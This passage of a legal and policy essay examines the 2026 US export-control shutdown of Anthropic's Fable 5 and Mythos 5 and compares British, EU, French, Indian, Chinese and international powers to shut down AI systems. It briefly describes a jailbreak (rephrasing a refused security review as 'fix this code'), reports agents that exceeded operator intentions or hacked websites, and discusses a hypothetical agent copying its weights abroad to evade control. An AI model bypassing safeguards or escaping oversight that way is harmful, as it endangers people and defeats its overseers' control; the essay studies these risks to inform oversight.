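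The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule would typically apply when a visiting engineer reads secret chip designs in a California laboratory. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons.

It is much less clear that someone who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, its dangerous outputs and any access to it. The weights are plainly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who handle them. Some outputs might count as information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. Access is the hardest to fit under the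 law, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend these controls to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law fell short.

The bureau's past statements also count against it. In 2016 it wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the government might cite distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Three days after the order, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the government's authority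 plausible. It is still plausible for weights and perhaps some outputs, but the worldwide ban on foreign access depended on the weakest of the three theories.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic had no way to keep only its American users online. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people open an account with an email address and are not asked for their nationality. Blocking foreign locations would not have been enough, even if users could not disguise where they were, because the order also covered foreign nationals in San Francisco, including some of Anthropic's own engineers. The company faced possible criminal penalties and had no grace period, so it switched both models off for everyone.

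The June 26 letter was far easier to comply with. Lutnick attached a list of approved organizations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 too, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could check customers against the list without asking for anyone's passport. Lutnick could probably have written the first order that way for Mythos 5, since Anthropic already knew which few organizations had it.

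### The evidence each side offered

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the government's side on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had jailbroken Fable 5, and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He thought that a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition. The worry is reasonable, because anyone who got past all of Fable 5's filters would have the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

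Anthropic replied that the researchers had not come close to that. It said they had asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and the model had found a few minor ones that were already known. According to Elly Rostoum, writing for the policy institute CEPA, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and added new code with planted flaws. She writes that Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code".

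In its later account, Anthropic added that the model had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic says it had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon technique unblocked only requests within that margin.

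The published evidence favors Anthropic's side of this argument, though Anthropic published most of it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing the government. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old safeguards, whose supposed weakness was the reason for the order, and the new ones, and agreed that both were extremely strong.

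The government may have had another reason. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The basis for the suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. If the suspicion was correct, it would justify haste far better than the Amazon report does, and it would fit a regulation about foreign military intelligence.

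Outsiders cannot judge that possibility, because the government never published its evidence. It did not officially release the June 12 letter either. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were the testing center's job. If the center did assess Amazon's technique before the order, it had less than a day.

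### What the shutdown cost

Few customers can have come to depend on Fable 5, because it had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Anthropic nevertheless described it as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Nobody seems to have measured the total cost of the shutdown.

One customer, the American legal software company Legion LegalTech, did describe severe harm. It sued the government on June 23 (The Next Web, 2026) and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability as a business. The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before it went offline. In Nolan's account, he did not describe any harm to patients.

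The order also took a tool away from people who defend computer networks. Mythos 5's users were trusted organizations that used it to find and fix software flaws. Those that Lutnick approved on June 26 had been without it for two weeks. Moussouris concluded that the controls had harmed American cybersecurity, and Axios reported that the withdrawal had also set back allies' cyber capabilities. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. Rozenshtein pointed out that this could have kept some of the people best able to fix the problem away from the model.

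Foreign competitors used the order to promote their own models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders, and a Japanese laboratory soon promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these releases as responses to the order. Z.ai's marketing may have been a response, but the company must have started developing the model before the order. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that when others control infrastructure, they can shut it off.

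### How the government lifted the order

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users still faced a minor inconvenience after the models returned.

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring the license requirement back if Anthropic broke its promises or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks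 earlier, the president had signed an executive order on AI that expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

### Speed, review and equal treatment

The government forced both models offline about a day after hearing Amazon's warning. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for stopping an export first and settling the technical merits later when officials fear that a dangerous capability is reaching foreigners. That makes sense for a temporary measure, but only if somebody settles the merits promptly. The June order ran "until further notice", with no deadline for the department to justify it.

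Courts offered little help. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from the main statutory provisions for challenging an agency's decision in court. Legion argued that no statute authorized the order, but dropped its case once Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The legal questions remain open, and any short shutdown is likely to end the same way because the order will usually expire before a judge can rule.

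The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. In the separate lawsuit over that label, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described the government's record as "slim". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied any connection between the disputes, and an administration official told Axios that other models had not reached the level of Mythos. That would be a good reason to restrict Mythos 5, but a weaker one to restrict Fable 5 if the bypass revealed only what GPT-5.5 would do without a bypass. In the government's favor, it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved customers, which OpenAI later did.

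Amodei had himself argued that month that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with safeguards against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) suggests that the Amazon report was such an assessment. It may have been, but Amazon also competes with Anthropic, which is a reason to want those safeguards.

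The case concerned feared misuse, and nobody alleged that either model had acted on its own. Anthropic could end any danger because it could switch off public access to both models and was willing to obey the government. If an agent copied its own weights to a server abroad, that would be a much clearer export than a user's question to Fable 5, but a license requirement would not stop the copy from running.

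## Who could order a shutdown in Britain, the European Union, India and China?

Most of the American emergency powers do not cover a homegrown AI agent because they require a war, a foreign threat or a failing power grid. British ministers have a general emergency law that could probably cover the hypothetical agent on leased servers. India and China can cut communications on similarly broad grounds, and India has done so often enough to show how officials use such a power. The European Union has a law specifically for AI models, but it works through requests and fines, which are slow.

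### Emergency regulations in Britain

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that take effect before Parliament has voted on them. The Act defines an emergency as "an event or situation which threatens serious damage to human welfare" or to the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Under the Act, damage to human welfare includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of health services, communications, transport or supplies of money and energy.

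The agent would probably qualify if it were seriously disrupting hospitals or the power supply in at least one region. Ministers would not have to call it war or terrorism. They could act even if the servers were abroad, although an operator there might ignore them.

The monarch normally makes the regulations by Order in Council, a formal order issued on ministers' advice. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a secretary of state or the Treasury commissioners can make the regulations alone. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that an emergency has happened or is about to, that the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it, and that the need is urgent.

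Ministers are supposed to use existing laws where those are adequate. But they can use the Act if existing laws might be too weak or too slow, or if they can't find out in time whether those laws apply. The last ground would be very useful in an AI emergency, when government lawyers might still be arguing over whether a telecoms statute covers a data center.

The regulations can do almost anything that an act of Parliament could. They could empower an official to order a data center operator to switch off a tenant's machines, or allow the official to requisition or destroy the machines, with or without compensation. Their effect must be proportionate to the emergency. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, ban strikes or create an offense that carries more than three months in prison.

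Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. A court can strike them down if they violate human rights.

On paper, Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the best legal basis for a shutdown order in any of the countries covered here, but nobody has practiced using it. Ministers did not invoke it even in the coronavirus pandemic, when they relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament. Unless civil servants had a draft ready, they would be writing the first regulations of their kind while the agent was still running.

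### Suspending a British telecoms provider

Using section 132 of the Communications Act 2003 takes much less drafting. The secretary of state can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a network, a service or "associated facilities", and Ofcom must comply. The minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to protect the public from a threat to public safety or public health, or in the interests of national security.

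The suspension lasts indefinitely unless the direction sets an end date. The company can object and propose a remedy only after the minister has acted. It can also appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court.

A minister could use section 132 to cut off the building where the agent runs from the internet by restricting the companies that carry its traffic. The minister's power to close the building itself is less clear. The Act's definition of associated facilities includes those that make other online services possible, which seems to cover data centers. But a colocation operator could argue that Parliament had telecoms equipment in mind, and a judge might agree.

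### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The British government wants a power that plainly covers data centers. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate any data center with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company runs it only for its own use, according to the responsible ministry's *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

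Clause 43 would let the secretary of state give a regulated company a binding direction in the interests of national security, if the direction is necessary and proportionate. The clause's list of what a direction may require is not exhaustive, so a minister could presumably order an operator to disconnect a tenant. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10 percent of its turnover, whichever is higher, and up to £100,000 for each further day.

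The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* had not become law by October 19, 2026. UK Parliament's page on the Bill shows that it passed the Commons on June 16 and was in committee in the Lords in early September. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled another amendment on October 19, intended to help it understand how AI security incidents happen. Even after the Bill becomes law, most of it will have no effect until ministers make regulations to bring it into force.

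Ministers did not design the Bill for AI. In February one of them called it "technology-agnostic" and told MPs that the government dealt with AI risks primarily at the point of use, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, a record of the debate. That wouldn't stop a minister from using clause 43 against an agent, because the Bill's definition of a security compromise includes any unauthorized access to a system. The national security test would be harder to meet. Stealing money from a few hundred businesses would be a serious crime if a person did it, but an agent that did so might not threaten the country.

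The government has since tried to widen the power. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes amendments from Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a minister, that would extend clause 43 to other companies whose work or supplies are essential to the economy or to daily life. In urgent cases, the secretary of state could add such companies by regulations before Parliament votes. Those regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approved them.

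Another of her amendments would create "vendor-related directions", which would let a minister tell an organization to stop using a particular supplier's goods or services. A minister could use one to make hospitals and power companies stop using a particular AI model, even if its developer was abroad and refused to withdraw it. This would take time, because the minister would have to consult the organization and the supplier where practicable, unless doing so would harm national security, and allow a reasonable time for compliance.

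Review is the weakest part of the scheme. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026) records that Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, had asked whether somebody in Parliament could scrutinize directions even where national security required redactions, and that the minister had said yes. In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would let companies appeal to the Upper Tribunal against penalties and findings that they broke the rules. The tribunal would decide for itself whether a penalty was justified. A company that objected to the direction itself would still have to seek judicial review, in which a judge mostly asks whether the minister acted lawfully, not whether the decision was right.

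The summer's incidents have made British ministers more interested in AI. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute. By then, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). A Labour backbencher had already proposed, in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers and the AI systems in them.

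### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Act's definition of recalling an AI system includes disabling its use, so a recall could amount to a shutdown.

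Several steps could come before the Commission asks for a measure. A scientific panel of independent experts may alert it that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk", the Commission can also ask for changes that would reduce the risk.

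The Act doesn't strictly require all of this before a recall. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond, but the Commission can postpone that hearing in urgent cases. A determined Commission could therefore send a request within days, perhaps faster if its staff already knew the model well.

The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so it depends on the provider to obey. It can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, after sending preliminary findings and hearing the company's reply. Large developers that sell in Europe would have good reason to comply, and most of them would probably do so. A fine is useless if the developer cannot stop the model, as in the hypothetical case. The provider can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force during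 the challenge unless a judge suspends it.

National regulators can themselves order a company to fix, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must evaluate the system first, and can then give the company at most 15 working days to comply, or much less. These are essentially the tools Europe uses for dangerous toasters and toys, which have a known seller, and they are very poorly suited to an agent that has copied itself to someone else's machines.

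The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so a government that needed to shut down a data center immediately would use its own law.

### France's TikTok block in New Caledonia

In 2024, France imposed an emergency block on TikTok throughout New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific. Riots had broken out there in May over a plan to let more recent residents vote in local elections. The prime minister, Gabriel Attal, ordered the block, arguing that rioters were using TikTok to organize and spread violence. It lasted about two weeks.

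The government had also declared a state of emergency, but the law on states of emergency allows it to block only online services that incite or glorify terrorism. The government's lawyers relied instead on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine from the First World War that lets French authorities exceed their normal powers in a grave crisis.

On April 1, 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that a prime minister could block a social network on this basis even though no statute provided for it. The block must be indispensable for dealing with particularly grave events, and officials must have no technical means of immediately taking a measure that restricts rights less. It may last only as long as they need to find such a measure and put it in place.

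The court annulled Attal's block because it failed this test. It agreed that the violence was grave enough, but he had blocked the whole service for as long as the unrest continued, rather than only until a milder measure could be found.

The ruling would apply well to AI. In the first hours of an emergency, officials may only be able to take broad measures, such as disconnecting an entire building, while engineers work out which accounts the agent is using. The French conditions would allow this, but officials would have to start looking for a narrower measure immediately and reconnect the other tenants once they had one. That seems to me a reasonable rule of thumb for any country, although the court was ruling on speech and a different judge might give officials more leeway to disconnect servers.

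The ruling came ten months after the block ended. An urgent-applications judge at the same court had refused to suspend the block while it was in force.

### India's suspension orders

India has the most detailed procedure of the four. Its Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the central government or a state government suspend telecommunication services "on the occurrence of any public emergency or in the interest of public safety". The suspension must also be necessary or expedient for one of several purposes, such as the security of the state, public order or preventing people from inciting a crime. Rules issued in November 2024 set out the procedure.

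In India, the home secretary, a senior civil servant who runs the home ministry under an elected minister, signs the order for the central government. An equivalent official signs for each state. In unavoidable circumstances another senior official can sign with prior authorization, but that order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The government must publish the order, with its reasons, the area it covers and its length, which cannot exceed 15 days.

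A review committee must meet within five days to consider whether the order complied with the Act. The cabinet secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, chairs the central committee, and each state has its own. The members are all civil servants in the government that issued the order, so the review is more a procedural check than an independent judgment.

The Act allows a suspension limited to particular people or equipment, so an Indian official could in principle disconnect the agent's data center and leave the neighborhood online. Most suspension orders, however, apply to whole districts. The power covers only communications, so the agent's machines could keep running.

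India can block an online service under a different law, section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which the government used against TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020. In an emergency, a senior official can block a service immediately, and a committee must then consider the case within 48 hours. This would be the more natural way to cut off public access to a dangerous chatbot, but it would not stop an agent that could keep running without customers.

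The 15-day limit exists because of a long shutdown in Kashmir. The government cut off phones and the internet there in August 2019, when it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, who edited the *Kashmir Times*, asked the Supreme Court to intervene because her reporters could not work.

In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on January 10, 2020, India's Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. It also ruled that an internet suspension must be proportionate and cannot be indefinite, and that the government must publish its orders so that people can challenge them. The rules at the time did not require repeated reviews, so the court ordered the review committee to examine each continuing suspension every seven working days.

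The court told officials to review their own orders but did not order the government to reconnect Kashmir, where full-speed mobile internet did not return until February 2021. Compliance has been inconsistent elsewhere too. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2021 that neither the home ministry nor the telecoms department kept records of how many shutdowns the states had ordered.

### China's regional restrictions

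China's Cybersecurity Law allows temporary measures in a specific region, such as restricting network communications, to protect national security and public order and to deal with a major sudden "social security incident". In Chinese emergency law, that term refers to events such as riots and terrorist attacks. The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve the measures. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 kept this power.

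An AI agent in a hospital's network is not obviously a social security incident, but that would hardly matter because the State Council decides. The law doesn't limit how long an order can last or provide for review by a court or other independent body. Requiring the State Council's approval stops a city government from using the power on its own, but it could cause delay if local officials had to wait for that approval.

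Before this law existed, the Chinese authorities disconnected most internet users in Xinjiang, a large region, for about ten months after deadly riots there in July 2009.

If a Chinese company runs a model openly, officials can use a simpler tool, the 2023 rules that let regulators order a company to suspend a generative AI service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. China's large cloud providers also work closely with the state. The Chinese government could probably get a known data center switched off faster and with far less argument than the British government or the EU could.

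China's national emergency response plan, which the Communist Party and the State Council revised in February 2025, includes AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. The amended Cybersecurity Law adds a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks. Neither creates a specific power to shut down a model or names the official who would decide.

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Time limit | Review |
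|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Threat of "serious damage to human welfare" or the environment, or war or terrorism | 30 days; 7 days after laying unless both Houses approve | Parliament and courts |
| Britain: Communications Act, section 132 | Secretary of state, through Ofcom | Threat to public safety or health, or national security | None unless the direction sets one | Competition Appeal Tribunal |
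| Britain: clause 43 (still a bill in October 2026) | Secretary of state | Security compromise that threatens national security | No automatic expiry | Parliament, subject to secrecy; judicial review |
| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None | EU courts |
| France: exceptional circumstances | Prime minister | Particularly grave events, with no milder measure immediately available | Until a milder measure is ready | Conseil d'État |
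| India: 2024 suspension rules | Central or state home secretary | "Public emergency" or "public safety", plus a listed purpose | 15 days per order | Committee of civil servants within 5 days; courts |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | State Council | National security, public order and major social security incidents | Described only as temporary | No independent review |

### How often shutdown powers serve political ends

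Access Now, a digital rights group, and its partners counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Myanmar, under military rule, had 85 and India had 84, the most of any democracy. Access Now linked 103 of the 296 to armed conflict, 74 to protests and 12 to elections. Some governments also cut off the internet to stop cheating in exams.

India's share is the most worrying part for anyone designing an AI shutdown law, because India already had written orders, a 15-day limit and a review committee. Access Now attributed 41 of the Indian internet shutdowns to protests and 23 to communal violence. Some of those may have been honest attempts to prevent killings over rumors. But state officials were clearly using an emergency power several times a month as an ordinary policing tool.

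The count is limited evidence about AI. Access Now defines a shutdown partly by its effect on a population's access to communications, and its count includes blocks on single platforms but probably wouldn't include an order that disconnected one tenant's servers. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate what share of all emergency orders are abusive. They do show that "public safety", a phrase British law also uses, can be interpreted very broadly.

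A power limited to shutting down AI systems might be harder to abuse than a broader one. Switching off AI servers does little to stop a demonstration, and a government that wanted to silence its critics would more likely block a social network. The risk of abuse grows as more people get their news and advice from AI models, because withdrawing a model before an election becomes more like blocking a newspaper.

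### Which safeguards courts have enforced

Courts have been most effective when a government broke a rule about who may decide. Zimbabwe cut off the internet in January 2019 during protests over fuel prices. Within a week, the High Court ruled that the minister who ordered it had no authority to do so under the law he cited, and providers restored service.

Courts have also insisted that shutdowns have a legal basis. In 2020 the Court of Justice of the Economic Community of West African States ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by shutting down the internet during protests in 2017, because no national law allowed it. The ruling came almost three years after the shutdown, but the court awarded modest damages to the journalist and organizations that had sued.

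Indian high courts have occasionally gone further than the Supreme Court did in the Kashmir case. In December 2019 the Gauhati High Court ordered the state of Assam to restore mobile internet during protests over a citizenship law, after the government failed to produce evidence that the danger continued. In 2022 the Calcutta High Court suspended an order cutting off the internet in parts of West Bengal during school exams.

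In Pakistan, the Islamabad High Court ruled in 2018 that the government could not suspend mobile service merely because it feared for public safety, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 2020.

Judges seem comfortable checking what they can read in a document, such as who signed an order, which law it cites and when it expires. They are far more reluctant to decide that there was no real danger, especially while there might still be one. The Assam case is a partial exception, but it came after several days of disruption. An AI shutdown might be over by then, which is a good argument for orders that expire without anyone going to court.

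None of these checks works if the order is secret. The Indian Supreme Court insisted on publication because people cannot challenge an order they haven't seen. The British amendments on vendor-related directions would let a minister forbid a company to disclose that it had received one, if secrecy was necessary and proportionate for national security. The government would normally have to publish a notice of the direction, but it could leave out anything that would harm national security if published. A business that lost its AI service might therefore not know whether a minister had ordered the shutdown or the service had failed for technical reasons.

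## Can a shutdown be ordered or imposed across borders?

A government can normally enforce an order only on its own territory, but an AI agent can run on servers in several countries at once and do harm in others. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. If the hypothetical agent on leased servers moved to a data center abroad, officials from the country it was attacking could not lawfully go there and shut it down without such a rule.

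AI agents have already caused trouble across borders. In the spring of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. In September, it emerged that another OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website. Tsvetelina van Benthem describes both incidents in *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and thinks such incidents could soon become disputes between states.

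### Asking the host government

The simplest approach is to ask the host government for its consent. If it agrees, the shutdown violates no country's sovereignty, and the host's own police can carry it out if its law allows.

Police forces have cooperated in this way against criminal software. In January 2021 authorities in eight countries took control of the servers behind Emotet, a large network of infected computers. German investigators had been working on the case since 2018. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, requires each member to keep a contact point open around the clock. Members can use it to have data preserved quickly, but the treaty does not oblige anyone to switch off a machine. China, India and Russia have not joined.

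The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal on AI incidents that the United States and China reached in September 2026. The deal could at least give the two governments somewhere to send an urgent request.

A government can also order a domestic company to shut down servers it runs abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, calls operators jurisdictional "hooks" because international law lets a state regulate its own nationals wherever they are. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 had worldwide effects partly because the company was under US jurisdiction. Ordering a domestic company to act could be the fastest method for a country with large cloud companies, but it is of little use to a country without them. The review also warns that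 a state claiming jurisdiction over a data center may not control it. The host government could order the same company to keep the machines running, and the staff in the building would be subject to the host's police.

### The Security Council

The UN Security Council can order every country to cut off an agent, but it must first find a threat to the peace under Article 39, in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Article 41 then allows it to order the complete or partial interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which surely covers the internet. The article's list of measures is not exhaustive, so the Council could presumably order a data center closed as well. Under Article 40, it could begin with a milder step, such as asking the host to isolate the servers while experts examined them.

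The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and people need not have caused the threat. In 2014 the Security Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as such a threat. But the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* notes that how AI bears on an Article 39 finding has not been fully worked out, and that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors.

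The UN Security Council can be quick when its members agree. In 1990 it condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait the same day, but took four more days to impose sanctions. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

Those five gave some idea of their positions on September 23, 2026, at the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Britain and France wanted international rules. China's ambassador warned against dividing the world into technological cliques. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, Xinhua, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador said states should decide on controls at the national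 level.

They were talking about regulation, and a government might vote differently if its own hospitals were failing. The veto would matter most if the data center were in the United States or China, where much of the world's AI computing is. Either country would probably veto a Security Council order to close a facility on its own territory unless it already thought the danger serious enough to close the facility itself.

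### Cutting the link from one side

A state can block traffic on its own networks without anyone's permission. The ITU (1992), the UN agency for telecommunications, recognizes in its constitution "the sovereign right of each State to regulate its telecommunication". Article 34 lets a member cut off private communications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws. Article 35 lets it suspend international service generally or only for certain connections, whether the traffic is outgoing, incoming or passing through, but it must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's secretary-general. Article 34 requires notice only when a state stops a telegram, and telegrams are now rare.

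These rights are useful if the agent's traffic has to cross the state's territory. A country where many undersea cables come ashore could cut off a neighbor almost completely, but that would also block the neighbor's harmless traffic. More often the agent's traffic would take another route, and any copies already inside the country would be unaffected.

### The plea of necessity

If the host refuses to help, a government might break into the servers remotely and disable them. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber operations by experts invited by a NATO-accredited center, concludes that a state can violate another's sovereignty this way. According to EJIL: Talk!, Rule 4 of the manual covers infringing a state's territorial integrity and interfering with functions that belong to its government. The British government doubts that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation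 can break. By contrast, the African Union said in 2024 that any unauthorized access by a state to computers on another's territory is unlawful.

Most governments would therefore need an excuse, and necessity is the most promising one. Its standard version is Article 25 of the *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted for the General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat Article 25 as customary law, which binds every state.

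The leading judgment on the plea of necessity is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part, fearing for the environment and for Budapest's drinking water. The Court rejected Hungary's later argument that it had acted out of necessity.

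The state must be protecting an *essential interest*. The court readily accepted that Hungary's environment was one, and hospitals and the electricity supply would surely qualify. The Dutch government also included banking when it set out its views on cyber operations in 2019.

The interest must face a *grave and imminent peril*. Hungary's case was weakest on this point because its fears about its water were too uncertain. The harm need not have happened yet, but the court required the peril to be "duly established" at the time and ruled that fearing a possible one was not enough. By "imminent" it meant immediate or close, though a distant peril could also qualify if it was certain and inevitable.

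An agent that was disrupting hospitals would meet the test fairly easily, but one that had escaped and copied itself without yet hurting anyone would be a much harder case. Its pursuers might sincerely believe that it would cause a catastrophe, but few of them could show that this was certain. The plea therefore works better against moderate, visible harm than against the extreme danger that worries many AI researchers.

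There are two ways around this difficulty. The commission's commentary allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. The Tallinn experts considered a peril imminent when the last opportunity to prevent it is about to pass, which would fit an agent about to spread too far to be recalled. However, the experts' opinion is not binding, and a state would still have to show that the agent would cause grave harm after it spread.

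Breaking the obligation must also be the *only way* to protect the interest. Hungary failed this condition too, because it could have purified river water for Budapest, though at a higher cost. The commission counts cooperation with other states as an alternative, so a government would have to ask the host first, unless asking would take too long. It would also have to try blocking the traffic on its own if that might work.

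The act must not *seriously impair an essential interest* of the other state or of the international community. Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes a state that pleads necessity as breaking an obligation owed to "a less imperilled State". Disabling one tenant's servers would probably meet this condition, but disabling the whole building would not if the host state's hospitals kept their records there.

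Finally, a state cannot use the plea if it *contributed to the situation*. The International Court of Justice found that Hungary had, so the plea would have failed even if the peril had been real. The contribution must be substantial, and tribunals can disagree about what that means. When Argentina pleaded necessity over its 2001 financial crisis, one arbitral tribunal blamed its economic policies and another found no serious evidence that Argentina was at fault. A government that had encouraged a company to release a dangerous model with few safeguards could face the same argument. The United States would be especially exposed because several leading developers are based there.

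The plea of necessity has worked when the danger was plain. In 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and leaked oil toward the coast. After attempts to save the ship failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission cites the case as an example of necessity. However, a working data center in another country would be a far harder target than a wreck at sea.

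A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay for the damage, and it must obey the original rule again as soon as the danger ends. Most international lawyers also think that necessity cannot excuse the use of force, so the plea might cover a remote command to stop a server but not a missile strike.

### Countermeasures and self-defense

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. Unlike necessity, it requires a prior wrong by the target state. An AI agent that had escaped from a private company would not normally be acting for the host government, and attribution may be disputed in any case. A government attacked by the agent would therefore have to argue that the host broke international law by failing to stop it.

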